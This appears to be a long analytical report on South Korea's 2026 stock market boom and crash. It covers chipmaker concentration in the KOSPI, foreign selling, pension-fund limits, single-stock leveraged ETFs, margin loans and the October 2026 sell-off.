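The figures treat preferred shares differently, but the trend is clear under each method. The January and April figures seem to include Samsung's preferred shares, while the June figures leave them out of the two companies' total but count them in the market's. *SK hynix closes in on 95% of Samsung Electronics' market cap* (Financial News, 2026) gives a different estimate for 19 June, 56.2%, probably because it excludes preferred shares altogether, as the index does.

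A 10% fall in both companies would therefore have taken 2.5% off the index in June 2025 and 5.9% at the peak.

By June the KOSPI had become a poor guide to how most Korean shares were doing. It first closed above 9,000 on 18 June, rising 2.25% that day even though only about 100 shares gained and roughly 810 fell (Lee, 2026, *Chip giants push KOSPI past 9,000, masking broader market weakness*). Between 1 and 19 June, 78% of KOSPI stocks fell.

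Financial News also reported an estimate that the KOSPI without the two chipmakers stood at about 4,110 on 19 June. This figure appears to be the other companies' 45.4% share of the index's 9,052 points, not an estimate of where the index would have been without the chip boom. It had been about 4,245 on 1 June, so the rest of the market lost about 3% while the whole index rose.

At the start of July the KOSPI had more than 900 stocks but was as concentrated as an index of 5.75 equally large companies. Financial News concluded that about six stocks were moving it. The 5.75 figure is 1 divided by the concentration measure used by FnGuide, a Korean financial data company, which squares each company's weight in the index and adds the results.

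Even six is too many. Suppose two companies have 28% each and 900 others share the remaining 44% equally:

1 ÷ (2 × 0.28² + 900 × (0.44/900)²) ≈ 6.4

Two giants are enough to produce a score of about six without any other large company in the index.

Other markets also depended heavily on a few companies. *TSMC, Samsung, and SK Hynix Dominate Asian Indices* (Seong, 2026) reports that in early June TSMC made up 41.5% of Taiwan's main index, the TAIEX, and the seven American technology companies known as the Magnificent Seven made up about a third of the S&P 500. At the time, Samsung and SK Hynix made up 55% of the KOSPI.

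Taiwan would rank as more concentrated than South Korea on FnGuide's measure, because one company with 41.5% of the index adds more to the sum of squares than two with 27.5% each. But the measure doesn't account for whether companies rise and fall together. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix sell the same kinds of chips to many of the same customers, so in a memory downturn they behave much like one company with 55% of the index. The American index has somewhat more protection because the Magnificent Seven include an online retailer, a carmaker and a phone maker, although several of the seven also spend heavily on AI.

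### Why foreign investors sold a rising market

Foreign investors sold a net 4.66 trillion won of main-board shares in all of 2025, and far more in 2026. *Foreign Investors Sell Stocks for Six Consecutive Months* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) gives the monthly figures from South Korea's financial regulator.

| 2026 | Foreign net selling, trillion won |
|---|---|
| January | 0.1 |
| February | 19.6 |
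| March | 43.5 |
| April | 4.0 |
| May | 47.0 |
| June | 49.3 |
| Total | 163.6 |

Some of this was ordinary profit-taking. Investors who had held SK hynix since the start of the year had more than quadrupled their money by 22 June, and selling some shares locked in part of that gain.

Many funds also had to sell SK hynix shares, even if their managers expected the price to keep rising, because fund rules and regulations often limit how much of a portfolio one company can make up. For example, a fund worth 100 might have a limit of 10% per company and hold 8 in SK hynix. If SK hynix doubles and everything else rises 10%, the fund is worth 117.2 and its SK hynix shares are worth 16, or 13.7% of the total. To get back to 10%, the manager has to sell 4.3, more than a quarter of the holding.

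Chetan Seth, a strategist at the Japanese bank Nomura, described clients' trades as "essentially forced selling". Nick Wilcox of the investment firm Man Group said the same of a significant part of the outflow in *It's Not That We Don't Trust Korea* (Seong, 2026). Sam Conrad, a fund manager at Jupiter Asset Management, said the fund had to sell Samsung Electronics and TSMC after they exceeded its limits.

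Foreign investors' share of the KOSPI's value rose from 36.3% at the end of 2025 to 39.2% on 15 May, even though they sold a net 98 trillion won of stock in between, according to Bloomingbit. The stocks they kept had risen faster than the market. Their selling looks much more like investors trimming large holdings of chip stocks than like investors leaving the market.

But portfolio limits do not explain the timing of the foreign selling very well. In April Samsung Electronics rose 32% and SK hynix 59%, which should have pushed many funds over their limits, but foreigners sold only 4 trillion won that month. The 47 trillion won they sold in May may have been a delayed response, since many funds adjust their holdings only at set times.

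There is also some evidence that foreign investors had doubts about AI itself. Financial News (2026) reported that a Bank of Korea official attributed the first-half outflow to rebalancing and "caution over global AI investments". The weak won gave foreigners another reason to sell, because it reduced the value of Korean shares in their own currencies. The brokers' explanation, "forced selling", was comforting because it implied that the sellers still liked the market and might return. It probably explained much of the selling up to May, but less of it by June.

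### Who bought instead

Households were the main buyers. Wilcox estimated that retail investors had put about 108 trillion won ($70 billion) into Korean shares in 2026 by early June, close to the 114 trillion won that foreigners had sold by the end of May. Some of the money was borrowed. *Margin financing balance reaches 39.4 trillion won, up fivefold in a year* (Kim, 2026) puts loans and credit used directly to buy shares at 39.4 trillion won. From late May, households could also buy leveraged funds tied to a single chipmaker.

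The pattern did not hold every day. On the day the KOSPI first closed above 9,000, foreigners bought a net 1.44 trillion won, while retail investors and institutions sold. The next day, foreigners and institutions sold, and retail investors bought 1.68 trillion won.

The National Pension Service (NPS), which manages the country's public pension fund, helped the KOSPI rise mostly by not selling. It sets a target for the share of its money in Korean stocks and a range around that target. The fund is supposed to rebalance by selling when rising prices push that share above the range and buying when falling prices push it below.

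In January 2026 the fund's management committee raised the target for Korean shares from 14.4% to 14.9% and suspended rebalancing until the end of June. By late May the fund held about 520 trillion won of Korean shares. Financial News (2026) calculated that the fund's upper limit of 19.9% allowed only about 358 trillion. Investors feared it would have to sell more than 160 trillion won of shares, about as much as foreigners sold in the half-year.

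On 28 May the committee raised the target to 20.8%. It also widened the range without publishing the new figures. Jun (2026), in *Market braces for pension fund's stock rebalancing*, reported that the main margin had doubled from 3 percentage points to 6. With a further 2 points that managers can use at their discretion, the ceiling became 28.8%:

old ceiling: 14.9 + 3 + 2 = 19.9%

new ceiling: 20.8 + 6 + 2 = 28.8%

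The new ceiling, applied to the same assets, comes to about 518 trillion won. That is almost exactly what the fund already owned, so the committee had in effect moved the limit to match the holding. Prices then rose further, and by 26 June Korean shares made up about 30% of the portfolio, above even the new ceiling.

The committee said it had considered the effect of large sales on the market. The fund's chairman, Kim Sung-joo, later told the National Assembly that rebalancing early in the year would have meant selling 800 billion won of shares a day. The opposition People Power Party alleged that the government had used retirement savings to support share prices before the local elections on 3 June, six days after the decision. *Korea's pension fund under fire after $152 bil. drop in reserves* (Jun, 2026) reports that the minutes of the January meeting remain confidential, so outsiders cannot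 tell which scenarios for a fall the committee considered.

The critics have a good argument even if politics played no part. A range is meant to make a fund sell after a large rise, and a ceiling that moves up with prices cannot do that. Selling 160 trillion won quickly would have hurt the market and the fund's own remaining shares. But the fund's Korean shares lost 108 trillion won of value in the third quarter, and because it had kept so many of them, it had little room to buy more when prices fell.

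Companies bought comparatively little of their own stock before the peak. Korea Exchange's *「월간 기업가치 제고 현황(‘26.6월)」발표* (2026) highlights several buyback decisions from June, including 300 billion won at Mirae Asset Securities and 100 billion won at the game developer Pearl Abyss. Foreign investors sold more than 100 times as much that month.

The big buybacks came after the first fall, so they supported prices in the late summer but did not contribute to the climb to 9,000. On 19 August SK hynix announced that it would buy and cancel 40 trillion won of its own shares, according to *KOSPI plunges more than 3% as Samsung, SK hynix shares tumble* (Jun, 2026). Cancelling shares gives each remaining one a claim on a larger part of the profit. By 14 October SK hynix had spent 37 trillion won, roughly 1 trillion per trading day since the announcement. Samsung Electronics completed a 15 trillion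 won program on 6 October, Lee reported. Together, these purchases equaled almost a third of what foreigners had sold in the first half.

### Forecasts of 12,000 and early warnings

The most optimistic forecasts in June put the KOSPI at 12,000. On 3 June, the American bank Goldman Sachs raised its 12-month target from 9,000 to 12,000, citing profit growth and a longer chip boom. Two Korean brokers, Hyundai Motor Securities and IBK Securities, gave the same number in their bullish scenarios. The index would have had to rise another 32% from its record close to reach that level.

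Hanwha Investment & Securities raised its target price for SK hynix by 164% to 4.3 million won, when the shares were trading at 2.919 million won. Its analyst, Park Jun-young, argued that SK hynix could now sustain large profits and noted that Micron traded at more than ten times earnings. Park's comparison shows that SK hynix was cheaper relative to earnings than a competitor in the same cyclical business, but not that either company's profits would last.

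Lee Kyoung-min of Daishin Securities expected new peaks, possibly 10,000, but said there could be a short-term correction along the way. Lee advised investors to allow for further gains until the earnings outlook began to weaken. That rule would have given no warning in June, because profit forecasts were still rising at the peak. Both chipmakers reported record quarterly profits at the end of July, in a week when their shares fell sharply.

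The sceptics mostly worried about concentration. In May Axios (2026) described South Korea's market as a "supersized, turbocharged version" of the American bet on AI. Rupal Agarwal, a strategist at the research firm Bernstein, said that concentration risk in Asian shares was unprecedented. Jeong Jeom-sig, the People Power Party's floor leader, complained that the index was giving people "a sense of deprivation rather than joy" because most shares were falling.

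Earlier in the year, the French bank Société Générale had made a more specific criticism in *Plunge in South Korean stocks saps an astounding market ride for now*. Despite the AI boom, large Korean companies' reported earnings per share had barely passed their 2018 and 2021 peaks, which the bank took as a sign of how volatile Korean profits still were. The enormous profits of the following months made the earnings comparison out of date, but the point about volatility still applied.

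The Bank of Korea came closest to identifying what later went wrong. In February it judged a lasting downturn in share prices unlikely because the chip industry was strong, but it listed doubts about the profitability and valuation of AI companies as a risk, according to The Asia Business Daily's *BOK Says "Limited Risk of Structural Downturn in KOSPI"*. None of these warnings included a date for when prices would turn. On 23 June, the day after the record close, the KOSPI fell 9.99% to 8,203.84, according to *Foreign sell-off in Samsung Electronics, SK hynix drags KOSPI down 10%* (Jun, 2026).

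## Leveraged funds, margin loans and the first fall, May to September 2026

By the time the KOSPI peaked in June, Korean households could make leveraged bets on the two chipmakers without borrowing from a broker. On 27 May 2026, 16 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which investors buy and sell like shares, began trading on the Korea Exchange, each tracking one company's shares. Fourteen aimed to return twice the daily change in the share price of Samsung Electronics or SK hynix, according to AMRO, a research body that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies. The other two were inverse funds, which aimed to gain twice what the share lost.

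### Why regulators allowed the funds

Korean rules had kept such funds off the local exchange, so investors bought them in Hong Kong and other markets. The Financial Services Commission (FSC), which writes South Korea's financial rules, wanted to bring that money back, according to Bloomingbit's *A 2x Samsung Electronics ETF is coming*. President Lee Jae Myung said in July that the authorities also hoped to steady the won, because Koreans who trade at home don't need to buy foreign currency.

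*Preying on Leveraged ETFs*, a Princeton University study of the episode (Zhao, 2026), reports that only Samsung Electronics and SK hynix passed the FSC's eligibility test. All the new money therefore went into bets on two companies that already made up about half of the market. Lee Sang-heon, an analyst at iM Securities, told 파이낸셜뉴스 that this concentration was the biggest problem with the funds.

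Buyers had to take a training course and keep 10 million won on deposit with their broker. FSC rules also required the funds' descriptions to include words such as "single-stock" and "leverage", so that investors would not mistake them for diversified funds.

Lee Chan-jin, governor of the Financial Supervisory Service, which examines financial firms and products, told the National Assembly in October that reviewers had reviewed the funds faster to meet the FSC's timetable. Jun (2026), in *Rushed single-stock leveraged ETF rollout leaves questions of responsibility unanswered*, noted that policymakers still had not explained who decided to introduce them.

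Investors traded more than 10 trillion won of the leveraged funds on the first day, nearly a third of all ETF trading, according to ANI's *Leveraged chip ETFs under scrutiny in Korea* (2026). The funds' assets grew from 4.3 trillion won to about 14 trillion in three weeks, peaked at 17.6 trillion, and had fallen to 9.92 trillion by late July.

Most buyers were individuals, and many held the funds for only hours. Daily turnover averaged 126.9% of the funds' shares up to 16 July, as Financial News' *Average Daily Turnover Reaches 130%... Leverage Products Hit by Short-Term Trading* (2026) reported. Trading in the 14 leveraged funds totalled 212 trillion won in June.

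The funds showed little sign of bringing Korean investors' money back from overseas. *Korea's leveraged chip ETFs struggle to bring investors home* (Lee, 2026) reports that 21 of the 50 American-listed securities Koreans bought most heavily between 2 June and 1 July were leveraged products, up from seven the month before. The new funds may even have introduced more people to leveraged investing.

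### The daily rebalancing trade

A twofold fund has to start each day with exposure worth twice its net assets, which are its assets minus its debts. Suppose a fund has 100 from investors, borrows another 100 and holds 200 of SK hynix shares. If the shares fall 10%, the holding is worth 180. The fund still owes 100, so its net assets fall to 80. Its exposure now has to be twice 80, or 160, so it has to sell 20 of shares. Fund managers call this daily rebalancing.

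The same steps give the trade for any fund. Let A be the net assets at the start of the day, L the multiple and r the share's return that day:

exposure after the price change = L × A × (1 + r)

exposure needed for the next day = L × A × (1 + L × r)

trade = needed − actual = L × (L − 1) × A × r

For a twofold fund, L × (L − 1) is 2. Suppose that all 17.6 trillion won had been in twofold funds and both shares had fallen 10%:

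2 × 17.6 trillion × (−10%) = −3.52 trillion

The funds would have had to sell about 3.5 trillion won, almost as much as foreign investors' net selling on the whole main board on 15 October. After a 10% rise they would have had to buy the same amount.

Inverse funds also sell after a fall, adding to the pressure rather than offsetting it. With a multiple of −2, they sell three times as much for each won of assets as funds with a multiple of 2, because −2 × −3 is 6 and 2 × 1 is 2. A fall increases an inverse fund's assets, so it needs a larger bet against the share, but the lower price has shrunk the bet it already has.

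Funds rebalance mostly around the closing auction, which runs from 3:20 to 3:30 p.m. and works like the one after a circuit breaker. Some of the selling does not reach the stock market directly, because many funds hold futures, which trade until 3:45, or have a contract with a bank that pays them the share's return. A bank that wants to avoid losses on such a contract has to make the trade the fund would otherwise have made.

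Fund assets are public, so any trader can estimate the size of the order hours before the close.

Funds in other countries added to this trading. Zhao calculates that leveraged products worldwide had to sell 4.3 trillion won of SK hynix stock on 5 June, when the share price fell 9.9%. That was 0.3% of the company's value but 36% of an average day's trading. Worldwide, the assets of leveraged products tied to SK hynix peaked at 37.5 trillion won. The Korean funds never held more than 17.6 trillion won for both companies combined, so more than half of the assets at that peak must have been in funds listed abroad, which Korean rules don't cover.

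### Why the funds lose money in a choppy market

A fund that rebalances daily buys after rises and sells after falls. If the price then turns back, it has bought high or sold low. Suppose a share rises 10% one day and falls 10% the next:

| | Share | Twofold fund |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| After a 10% rise | 110 | 120 |
| After a 10% fall | 99 | 96 |

The share has lost 1% and the fund 4%, although the fund returned exactly twice the share's change each day. An investor who borrowed 100, bought 200 of shares and made no further trades would have lost only 2. The fund lost 2 more because it rebalanced after the first day, buying another 20 of shares, which then fell 10%.

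These losses grow with the square of the daily moves, so they are about four times as large for a share that moves twice as much each day. SK hynix shares, which had very large daily moves, fell 17.9% between 27 May and 16 July, and a leveraged fund on them lost 47.5% (Park, 2026, *Asset manager's rare warning reaffirms risks of single-stock leveraged ETFs*). If the shares had fallen by the same small percentage every day, a fund with twofold leverage would have lost about 33%. Most of the remaining loss came from the daily swings.

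Bae Jae-kyu, head of Korea Investment Management, told investors in a Facebook post on 20 July to get out of the funds, although the company sold some of them itself. Bae later deleted the post, which said, "No one anticipated volatility on this scale."

### Margin loans and forced sales

Other households borrowed directly from their brokers. In a margin loan, the broker lends money to buy shares and keeps the shares as collateral. If the shares lose too much value and the investor doesn't add money, the broker sells them in a forced sale.

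Suppose an investor buys 100 of shares with 45 of savings and a loan of 55, and the broker requires collateral worth at least 140% of the loan. The shares then have to stay above 77, so a fall of 23% uses up the cushion. If they drop to 70, the broker has to sell 17.5 of them and repay part of the loan before the rest is enough collateral:

(70 − 17.5) ÷ (55 − 17.5) = 1.4

A further fall of 7 has forced the sale of a quarter of the shares. If many investors bought at similar prices, their brokers sell at about the same time, which can push the price low enough to force the sale of the next group's shares.

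Margin loans reached a record 38 trillion won on 29 May, according to *KOSPI rout pushes forced stock sales to highest level* (Jun, 2026). On 9 June, borrowers owed 4.47 trillion won on Samsung Electronics shares and 3.97 trillion on SK hynix. Noh Dong-gil, an analyst at Shinhan Securities, estimated that much of the recent borrowing had entered the market when the KOSPI was between 8,200 and 8,400, and that forced sales became much more likely at losses of around 20%. A 20% fall from that range would take the index to roughly 6,560 to 6,720.

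Brokers also offer shorter-term credit, in which the buyer pays 30–40% of the price at once and owes the rest two business days later. If the buyer misses the payment, the broker sells the shares in the next morning's opening auction. Selling by leveraged funds at the close could therefore lead to selling by brokers the following morning.

Forced sales jumped to 166.2 billion won on 5 June, the highest figure since October 2023. Earlier that week they had been between 16.8 billion and 33.1 billion won a day. Jun described the 5 June sales as sales against margin loans, but they were 9.1% of the credit outstanding in the same data, which implies total credit of only about 1.8 trillion won. The figure therefore almost certainly covers sales against the two-day credit and leaves out those against the much larger margin loans.

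Even so, the 166 billion won of forced sales was less than 4% of what leveraged products had to sell in SK hynix alone that day. Such sales in early June were a sign of stress among borrowers, but they can have had only a small direct effect on the market.

### From 8 June to the end of July

The first fall took almost two months, with violent rebounds in between.

| 2026 | KOSPI close | Change on the day | Circuit breaker |
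|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 8,160.59 | −5.54% | No |
| 8 June | 7,484.41 | −8.29% | Yes |
| 9 June | 8,096.93 | +8.18% | No |
| 23 June | 8,203.84 | −9.99% | Yes |
| 2 July | 7,648.09 | −7.89% | No |
| 28 July | about 6,023 | −10.8% | Yes |
| 29 July | 5,663.24 | −5.98% | Yes |

The exchange also halted trading on 26 June and on 7 and 13 July, which made seven circuit breakers in less than eight weeks.

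On 8 June the halt came at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after the market opened. Analysts traced the fears about chip profits to Broadcom's latest earnings report. They also pointed to expected increases in American interest rates and uncertainty about SpaceX's stock market listing, Jun reported. The won had opened at 1,555.2 to the dollar, its weakest level in more than 17 years.

Kim Joong-won of Hyundai Motor Securities called the fall a short-term adjustment and said the AI investment cycle was not ending. His view looked right at first, because the KOSPI set its record close two weeks later.

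A more serious slide began on 23 June. On 2 July Samsung Electronics fell 9% and SK hynix fell 14.5%, so holders of funds that track twice SK hynix's daily move lost about 29% in one day. Newsway (2026) linked the drop to fears, which had started with Meta, that AI investment would slow. The shares rebounded the next day.

The worst two days came next, on 28 and 29 July. Investors worried that large technology companies would slow their spending on data centers. On the second day SK hynix fell 9.61% despite its record profit, and Samsung Electronics lost 5.23%. Lee (2026) reports in *Seoul stocks plunge for 2nd day amid growing panic sell-off* that SK hynix had disappointed investors by giving no concrete plan to return money to shareholders. Iran had also said it had seized oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, which raised the prospect of higher oil prices and inflation just before a US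 interest-rate decision.

The KOSPI rose as high as 6,228.52 on the morning of 29 July, then fell more than 15% to 5,262.77 in the same session. The low was 12.6% below the previous close, close to the 15% fall at which the exchange would have halted trading a second time. The index recovered part of the loss to close at 5,663.24, 39.7% below its intraday high of 19 June.

Households, the main buyers in the first half of the year, sold a net 2.93 trillion won that day. Foreign investors sold a net 764 billion won, while institutions bought a net 3.61 trillion. The index had fallen well below the range where Noh estimated forced sales would occur, so some of the household selling was probably forced, but the daily figures don't separate forced sales from panic selling.

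Other markets fell much less. Taiwan's TAIEX lost 4.65% and Japan's Nikkei 2.81%, and the main American index of chip shares had dropped 4.49% overnight. Han Ji-young, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, said that crashes of this size had usually come with a financial crisis, a war or a burst bubble, but that there were few clear signs of such a crisis. Many analysts therefore looked for a cause inside the Korean market, and the leveraged funds were the obvious candidate.

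### Warnings and tighter rules

Officials had begun to turn against the funds before the worst of the fall. On 22 June, the day of the record close, Lee Chan-jin said, "Looking back, I regret approving them."

Two days later the Bank of Korea, the central bank, still wrote that the funds could help keep Korean money at home. But on 5 July, in an answer to an opposition lawmaker, it warned that they could worsen one-way trading in the two chipmakers. It added that a sharp fall could increase both household losses and market swings as investors withdrew money and the funds rebalanced. *BOK joins warnings over Samsung, SK hynix leveraged ETFs* (Lee, 2026) called the warning rare. On 7 July *Calls grow to delist Samsung, SK hynix leveraged ETFs* (Jun, 2026) reported that Ahn Cheol-soo, a lawmaker from the People Power Party, wanted the exchange to remove the funds.

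The authorities kept the funds but made them harder to buy. On 16 July they suspended new listings, according to the FSC's *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026). They also banned marketing and raised the minimum deposit from 10 million won to 30 million, all of it in cash. Investors had been able to cover 70% of the old deposit with shares and other securities, so the cash they needed rose from about 3 million won to 30 million (Financial News, 2026). Critics complained that the rules put pressure only on individual investors.

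The FSC (2026) had planned to introduce the new deposit in August but brought it forward to 31 July. From 19 August, new investors also had to practice with simulated trades first. On 29 July the finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, and the FSC chairman, Lee Eog-weon, apologized for introducing the funds.

Trading fell from 12.4 trillion won on 30 July to 0.7 trillion on 11 August, according to the FSC's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026). 윤 (2026) reported in *레버리지 ETF 규제 한 달…거래 90% 줄었지만 '불씨' 남았다* that trading over the whole of August was 92.5% lower than in July.

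But the size of the funds' daily rebalancing orders depends on their assets, not on trading volume, and assets fell more slowly than volume. Investors withdrew a net 1.4 trillion won between 4 and 10 August, a small part of the 9.92 trillion won the funds held in late July. Noh warned that the money left in the funds could still amplify a large price move.

The rules also did not apply to margin loans. On 28 August, borrowers held 8.6% more Samsung Electronics shares and 9.8% more SK hynix shares on margin than on the day before the funds started trading.

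### How much of the fall the funds caused

Lee (2026), a business professor at Dongguk University, calculated that on 14 July the funds were worth only 0.36% of the value of the common shares of the two chipmakers they followed. Their orders were much larger relative to trading at the close.

The closing auction's share of trading in the two companies rose from 7.3% to 9.8% after the launch, according to Zhao. The broker DB Securities put it at around 9% and estimated that the market could safely absorb funds of 5.5 trillion won, as Park (2026), in *Samsung Electronics and INICS Corporation Leverage ETF “Wag the Dog” Effect Intensifies*, reported. Financial News (2026) listed the inputs but printed the won amounts ten times too small. With the amounts corrected, investors traded about 24.6 trillion won of the two shares a day. DB Securities assumed a daily move of 4% and allowed the funds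 at most 20% of the closing auction:

24.6 trillion × 9% × 20% ÷ (2 × 4%) ≈ 5.5 trillion

On the same inputs, once the funds had grown to 17.6 trillion won, a 4% fall required them to sell 1.4 trillion won, or about 64% of an ordinary closing auction. A 10% fall required sales of about 1.6 times the auction. The funds' actual share of closing trades was smaller because they made part of the adjustment in futures. These figures also leave out funds listed abroad, which added to the selling.

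Other traders can profit from a large order that everyone can predict. If American chip shares fall overnight, traders in Seoul know that SK hynix will probably open lower and that the funds will have to sell at the close. They sell in the morning, which lowers the price further and makes the funds' order bigger. Then they buy the shares back from the funds in the closing auction. Zhao argues that this happened on a large scale in Korea, and that no single trader had to manipulate the price for it to work.

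Price movements were consistent with that account. After the launch, the two shares reversed about 75% of their first-day reaction to overnight American market news by the next day's close. The same shares showed no such reversal before the launch, and neither did shares in other large Korean companies or American shares with their own leveraged funds. The study covers only about nine weeks of trading after the launch, but these comparisons make coincidence less likely.

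The funds moved prices more in Korea than in the United States because their orders were larger relative to the market. In Zhao's measurements, when SK hynix moved 1%, the funds traded enough to push its closing price about another 0.5% in the same direction, before other traders responded. For nearly all the American shares, the figure was between 0.03% and 0.10%.

Selling linked to SK hynix also affected Samsung Electronics. *The Loop-Gain Matrix* (Woo, 2026) found that after the launch, Samsung's share price tended to reverse overnight following large moves in SK hynix, especially when the SK hynix funds were big. Woo estimates that about 41% of the variance in the funds' distortion of Samsung's closing price came from the SK hynix funds. Traders who buy or sell both stocks together could spread this pressure from one to the other, so a regulator that watches each company's funds separately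 would miss part of it.

There is still a strong case that the funds were more a symptom of the boom than the cause of the fall. The KOSPI had already triggered circuit breakers on 4 and 9 March, as war broke out between the United States and Iran. The VKOSPI, which measures the volatility investors expect over the next 30 days, had risen from 28.85 at the end of 2025 to 70.78 by the day the funds launched. It reached a record 97.99 on 29 June, according to The Standard's *What are leveraged ETFs and how are they driving the AI rally*.

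Kim Sung-no of BNK Securities said the funds alone could not explain the rush into chip shares, given rising profit forecasts. Lee Hyo-seob of the Korea Capital Market Institute said the funds "simply magnify" volatility that already existed.

Zhao's estimates largely support that view. Without the funds' feedback, SK hynix's annualized volatility after the launch would have been 100%, compared with an actual 136.7%. That is the difference between typical daily moves of about 6.3% and 8.6%. (Other assumptions in the study put the funds' contribution anywhere from 19 to 38 percentage points.) But the feedback barely changed how far the shares fell:

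| Fall from peak to trough | Actual | Estimate without the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 50.1% | 43.5–49.2% |
| Samsung Electronics | 38.0% | 34.4–37.5% |

These estimates may understate the funds' role because they treat all other news and selling as independent of the funds, even if the swings frightened households into selling or pushed margin borrowers past their limits. But these indirect effects would have to be very large for the funds to be the main reason for a fall of this size. The funds made the daily swings much worse, but doubts about future chip profits better explain why prices ended up so much lower.

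Experts also disagree about the remedy. AMRO suggested spreading the rebalancing trades over a longer period, and on 28 July the FSC chairman had asked fund managers to move them away from the close. Zhao's simulations suggest that this could increase volatility. American news from the previous night already determines much of the funds' order, so traders can act on it at the opening whenever the funds trade. Splitting the rebalancing into two trades at different times of day, each based on the price at that moment, raised SK hynix's simulated volatility from 136.7% to 146.9%. Basing the order on the average closing price over three days worked much better, although the funds would no longer return exactly twice each day's change.

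### The rebound in August

In August the KOSPI climbed back above 7,000, about 24% higher than its close on 29 July. *단일종목 레버리지 ETF 쏠림 완화… “코스닥보단 코스피에 수혜* (김, 2026) reports that some analysts had expected the index to benefit if money stopped crowding into the leveraged funds. The funds could also push a rising market higher, because their formula makes them buy after a rise as well as sell after a fall.

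SK hynix gave investors the clearest reason to buy when it announced a 40 trillion won buyback, and its shares rose 12% the next day. The company's average daily purchases equaled roughly 7% of the daily trading in its shares between late May and mid-July. Samsung Electronics announced a plan worth 110 trillion won, but its shares fell more than 8% because most of the money was to go to cash dividends instead of buybacks. The VKOSPI had dropped to 46.54 by 31 August, still far above 30, the level that usually marks a volatile market.

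Short covering probably added to the rebound. A short seller borrows a share, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. Someone who shorted SK hynix at 1.84 million won on 16 July and bought it back at 1.401 million on 29 July made 439,000 won per share before costs. After a fall this steep, many short sellers have profits that they can collect only by buying shares. Those who wait can lose money quickly if a huge buyback announcement lifts the price, which forces some of them to buy too and pushes the price up further.

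The size of short covering's effect in August is hard to judge because the daily figures for foreign, institutional and retail investors don't separate it from other purchases. Short covering is also weak support for a recovery, because short sellers return the shares they buy to the lenders and stop buying once their positions are closed.

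## The doubts that built up from 6 to 14 October 2026

The KOSPI fell in every session from 6 October to the crash on 15 October, losing about 20% in those seven trading days. It had lost roughly 8% by 12 October. It then fell another 5.46% on 13 October, its first large one-day loss of the month, and 0.44% on 14 October.

The slide began before most of the bad news. American AI shares were still rising on 6 October, when Nvidia had gained for five sessions in a row and the market value of AMD, its main rival in AI processors, reached a record, according to 郑 (2026), in *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期，多只美股半导体股集体下挫*. One likely domestic cause of the early losses was that the market was losing two big, regular buyers of chip shares, as Samsung Electronics completed its 15 trillion won buyback on 6 October and SK hynix's larger program was close to its end.

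### Samsung's record quarter

On the morning of 8 October, Samsung Electronics published a preliminary estimate of 107.4 trillion won for its third-quarter operating profit. This made it the first Korean company to earn more than 100 trillion won in a quarter, as Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics 1st Korean firm to top $80 bil*. The profit was Samsung's fourth record in a row, but the KOSPI fell that day.

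| Trillion won | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026, analysts' forecast | Q3 2026, Samsung's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 171.5 | 200.6 | 195 |
| Operating profit | 89.5 | 106.6 | 107.4 |
| Margin | 52% | 53% | 55% |

Samsung's third-quarter operating profit beat the forecast by less than 1%, and revenue was almost 3% below its forecast. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics smashes records with Q3 operating profit* (2026) gives a lower profit forecast of 105.7 trillion won, but profit beat even that by less than 2%. Share prices already reflect what analysts expect, so a record profit that analysts have forecast gives investors little reason to buy.

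Samsung's total profit was impressive, but its growth had slowed. Profit nearly tripled in the first quarter, then grew by 57% in the second and 20% in the third. Nam wrote that DRAM prices were still rising at double-digit rates, but more slowly than before. Investors who thought the boom was nearing its peak could read the result as support for their view.

The stronger won also reduced profit, because Samsung sells most of its chips in dollars. A chip sold for $100 brought in 155,500 won at the 8 June exchange rate and about 133,500 won at the 12 October rate.

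Analysts estimated that Samsung's memory business earned around 110 trillion won, more than the whole company, because its other businesses lost money overall. They estimated that the division that makes phones, televisions and appliances lost between 1.1 trillion and 2.64 trillion won. Phone makers were paying more for memory, while consumers were keeping their old phones for longer.

Kim Sun-woo, an analyst at Meritz Securities, was optimistic and expected the memory shortage to become more obvious in 2027. Nam noted that long-term contracts covered a growing part of Samsung's sales. But Samsung would not publish profits by division until 29 October, so for three weeks investors had only estimates of how much each product earned.

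### OpenAI's revenue

On 8 October, after the Korean market had closed, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had told prospective investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion. Annualized revenue is the current rate of sales extended over a full year. Two months earlier, the press had widely reported a figure of $68 billion, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026).

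CoreWeave fell 8% that day, Oracle 5.5% and Nvidia 2.9%. South Korea had a public holiday on Friday 9 October, so Korean investors could not react until Monday.

The two revenue figures measure different things. A source told reporters that the $68 billion included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners, to make it comparable with its rival Anthropic's published numbers, while the $50 billion was net. If a customer pays a partner $100 for OpenAI's models and the partner keeps $20, gross revenue is $100 and net revenue is $80. The $18 billion gap is therefore not evidence that sales had fallen. OpenAI also told investors that its annualized revenue had grown by 77% in the third quarter.

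The lower figure matters more for the memory makers, though, because OpenAI can pay for computing only with money it receives or raises. Its suppliers had also become involved in its finances. 郑 reports that Nvidia was considering guaranteeing $250 billion of OpenAI's data center financing, and that Broadcom was in early talks about $50 billion of debt to help OpenAI pay for custom chips. If OpenAI's revenue disappoints, these companies could lose sales and be left with some of its debts, and they would then order less HBM.

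That week, after a series of safety incidents with its models, OpenAI ruled out a 2026 stock market listing that could have raised a lot of money. It also paused some work on its most advanced models.

The worry about sales proved partly justified. Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026) cites a Guardian report of 4 December that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets and had struggled to increase sales since September. In October, however, investors were reacting mostly to a change of definition.

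### CXMT's new memory design

On Saturday 10 October, the president of ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, told a conference in Shanghai that the company would introduce a server memory module with a new type of cell by the end of the year. *China's CXMT pushes into next-gen DRAM, but can it compete on cost?* (Jie, 2026) describes the design.

Engineers measure the area of a DRAM cell, which holds one bit, in units of F², where F is the size of the smallest feature the manufacturing process can make. A conventional cell covers 6F². CXMT's design uses a vertical transistor, which reduces the area to 4F², so 50% more cells fit into the same space at the same F.

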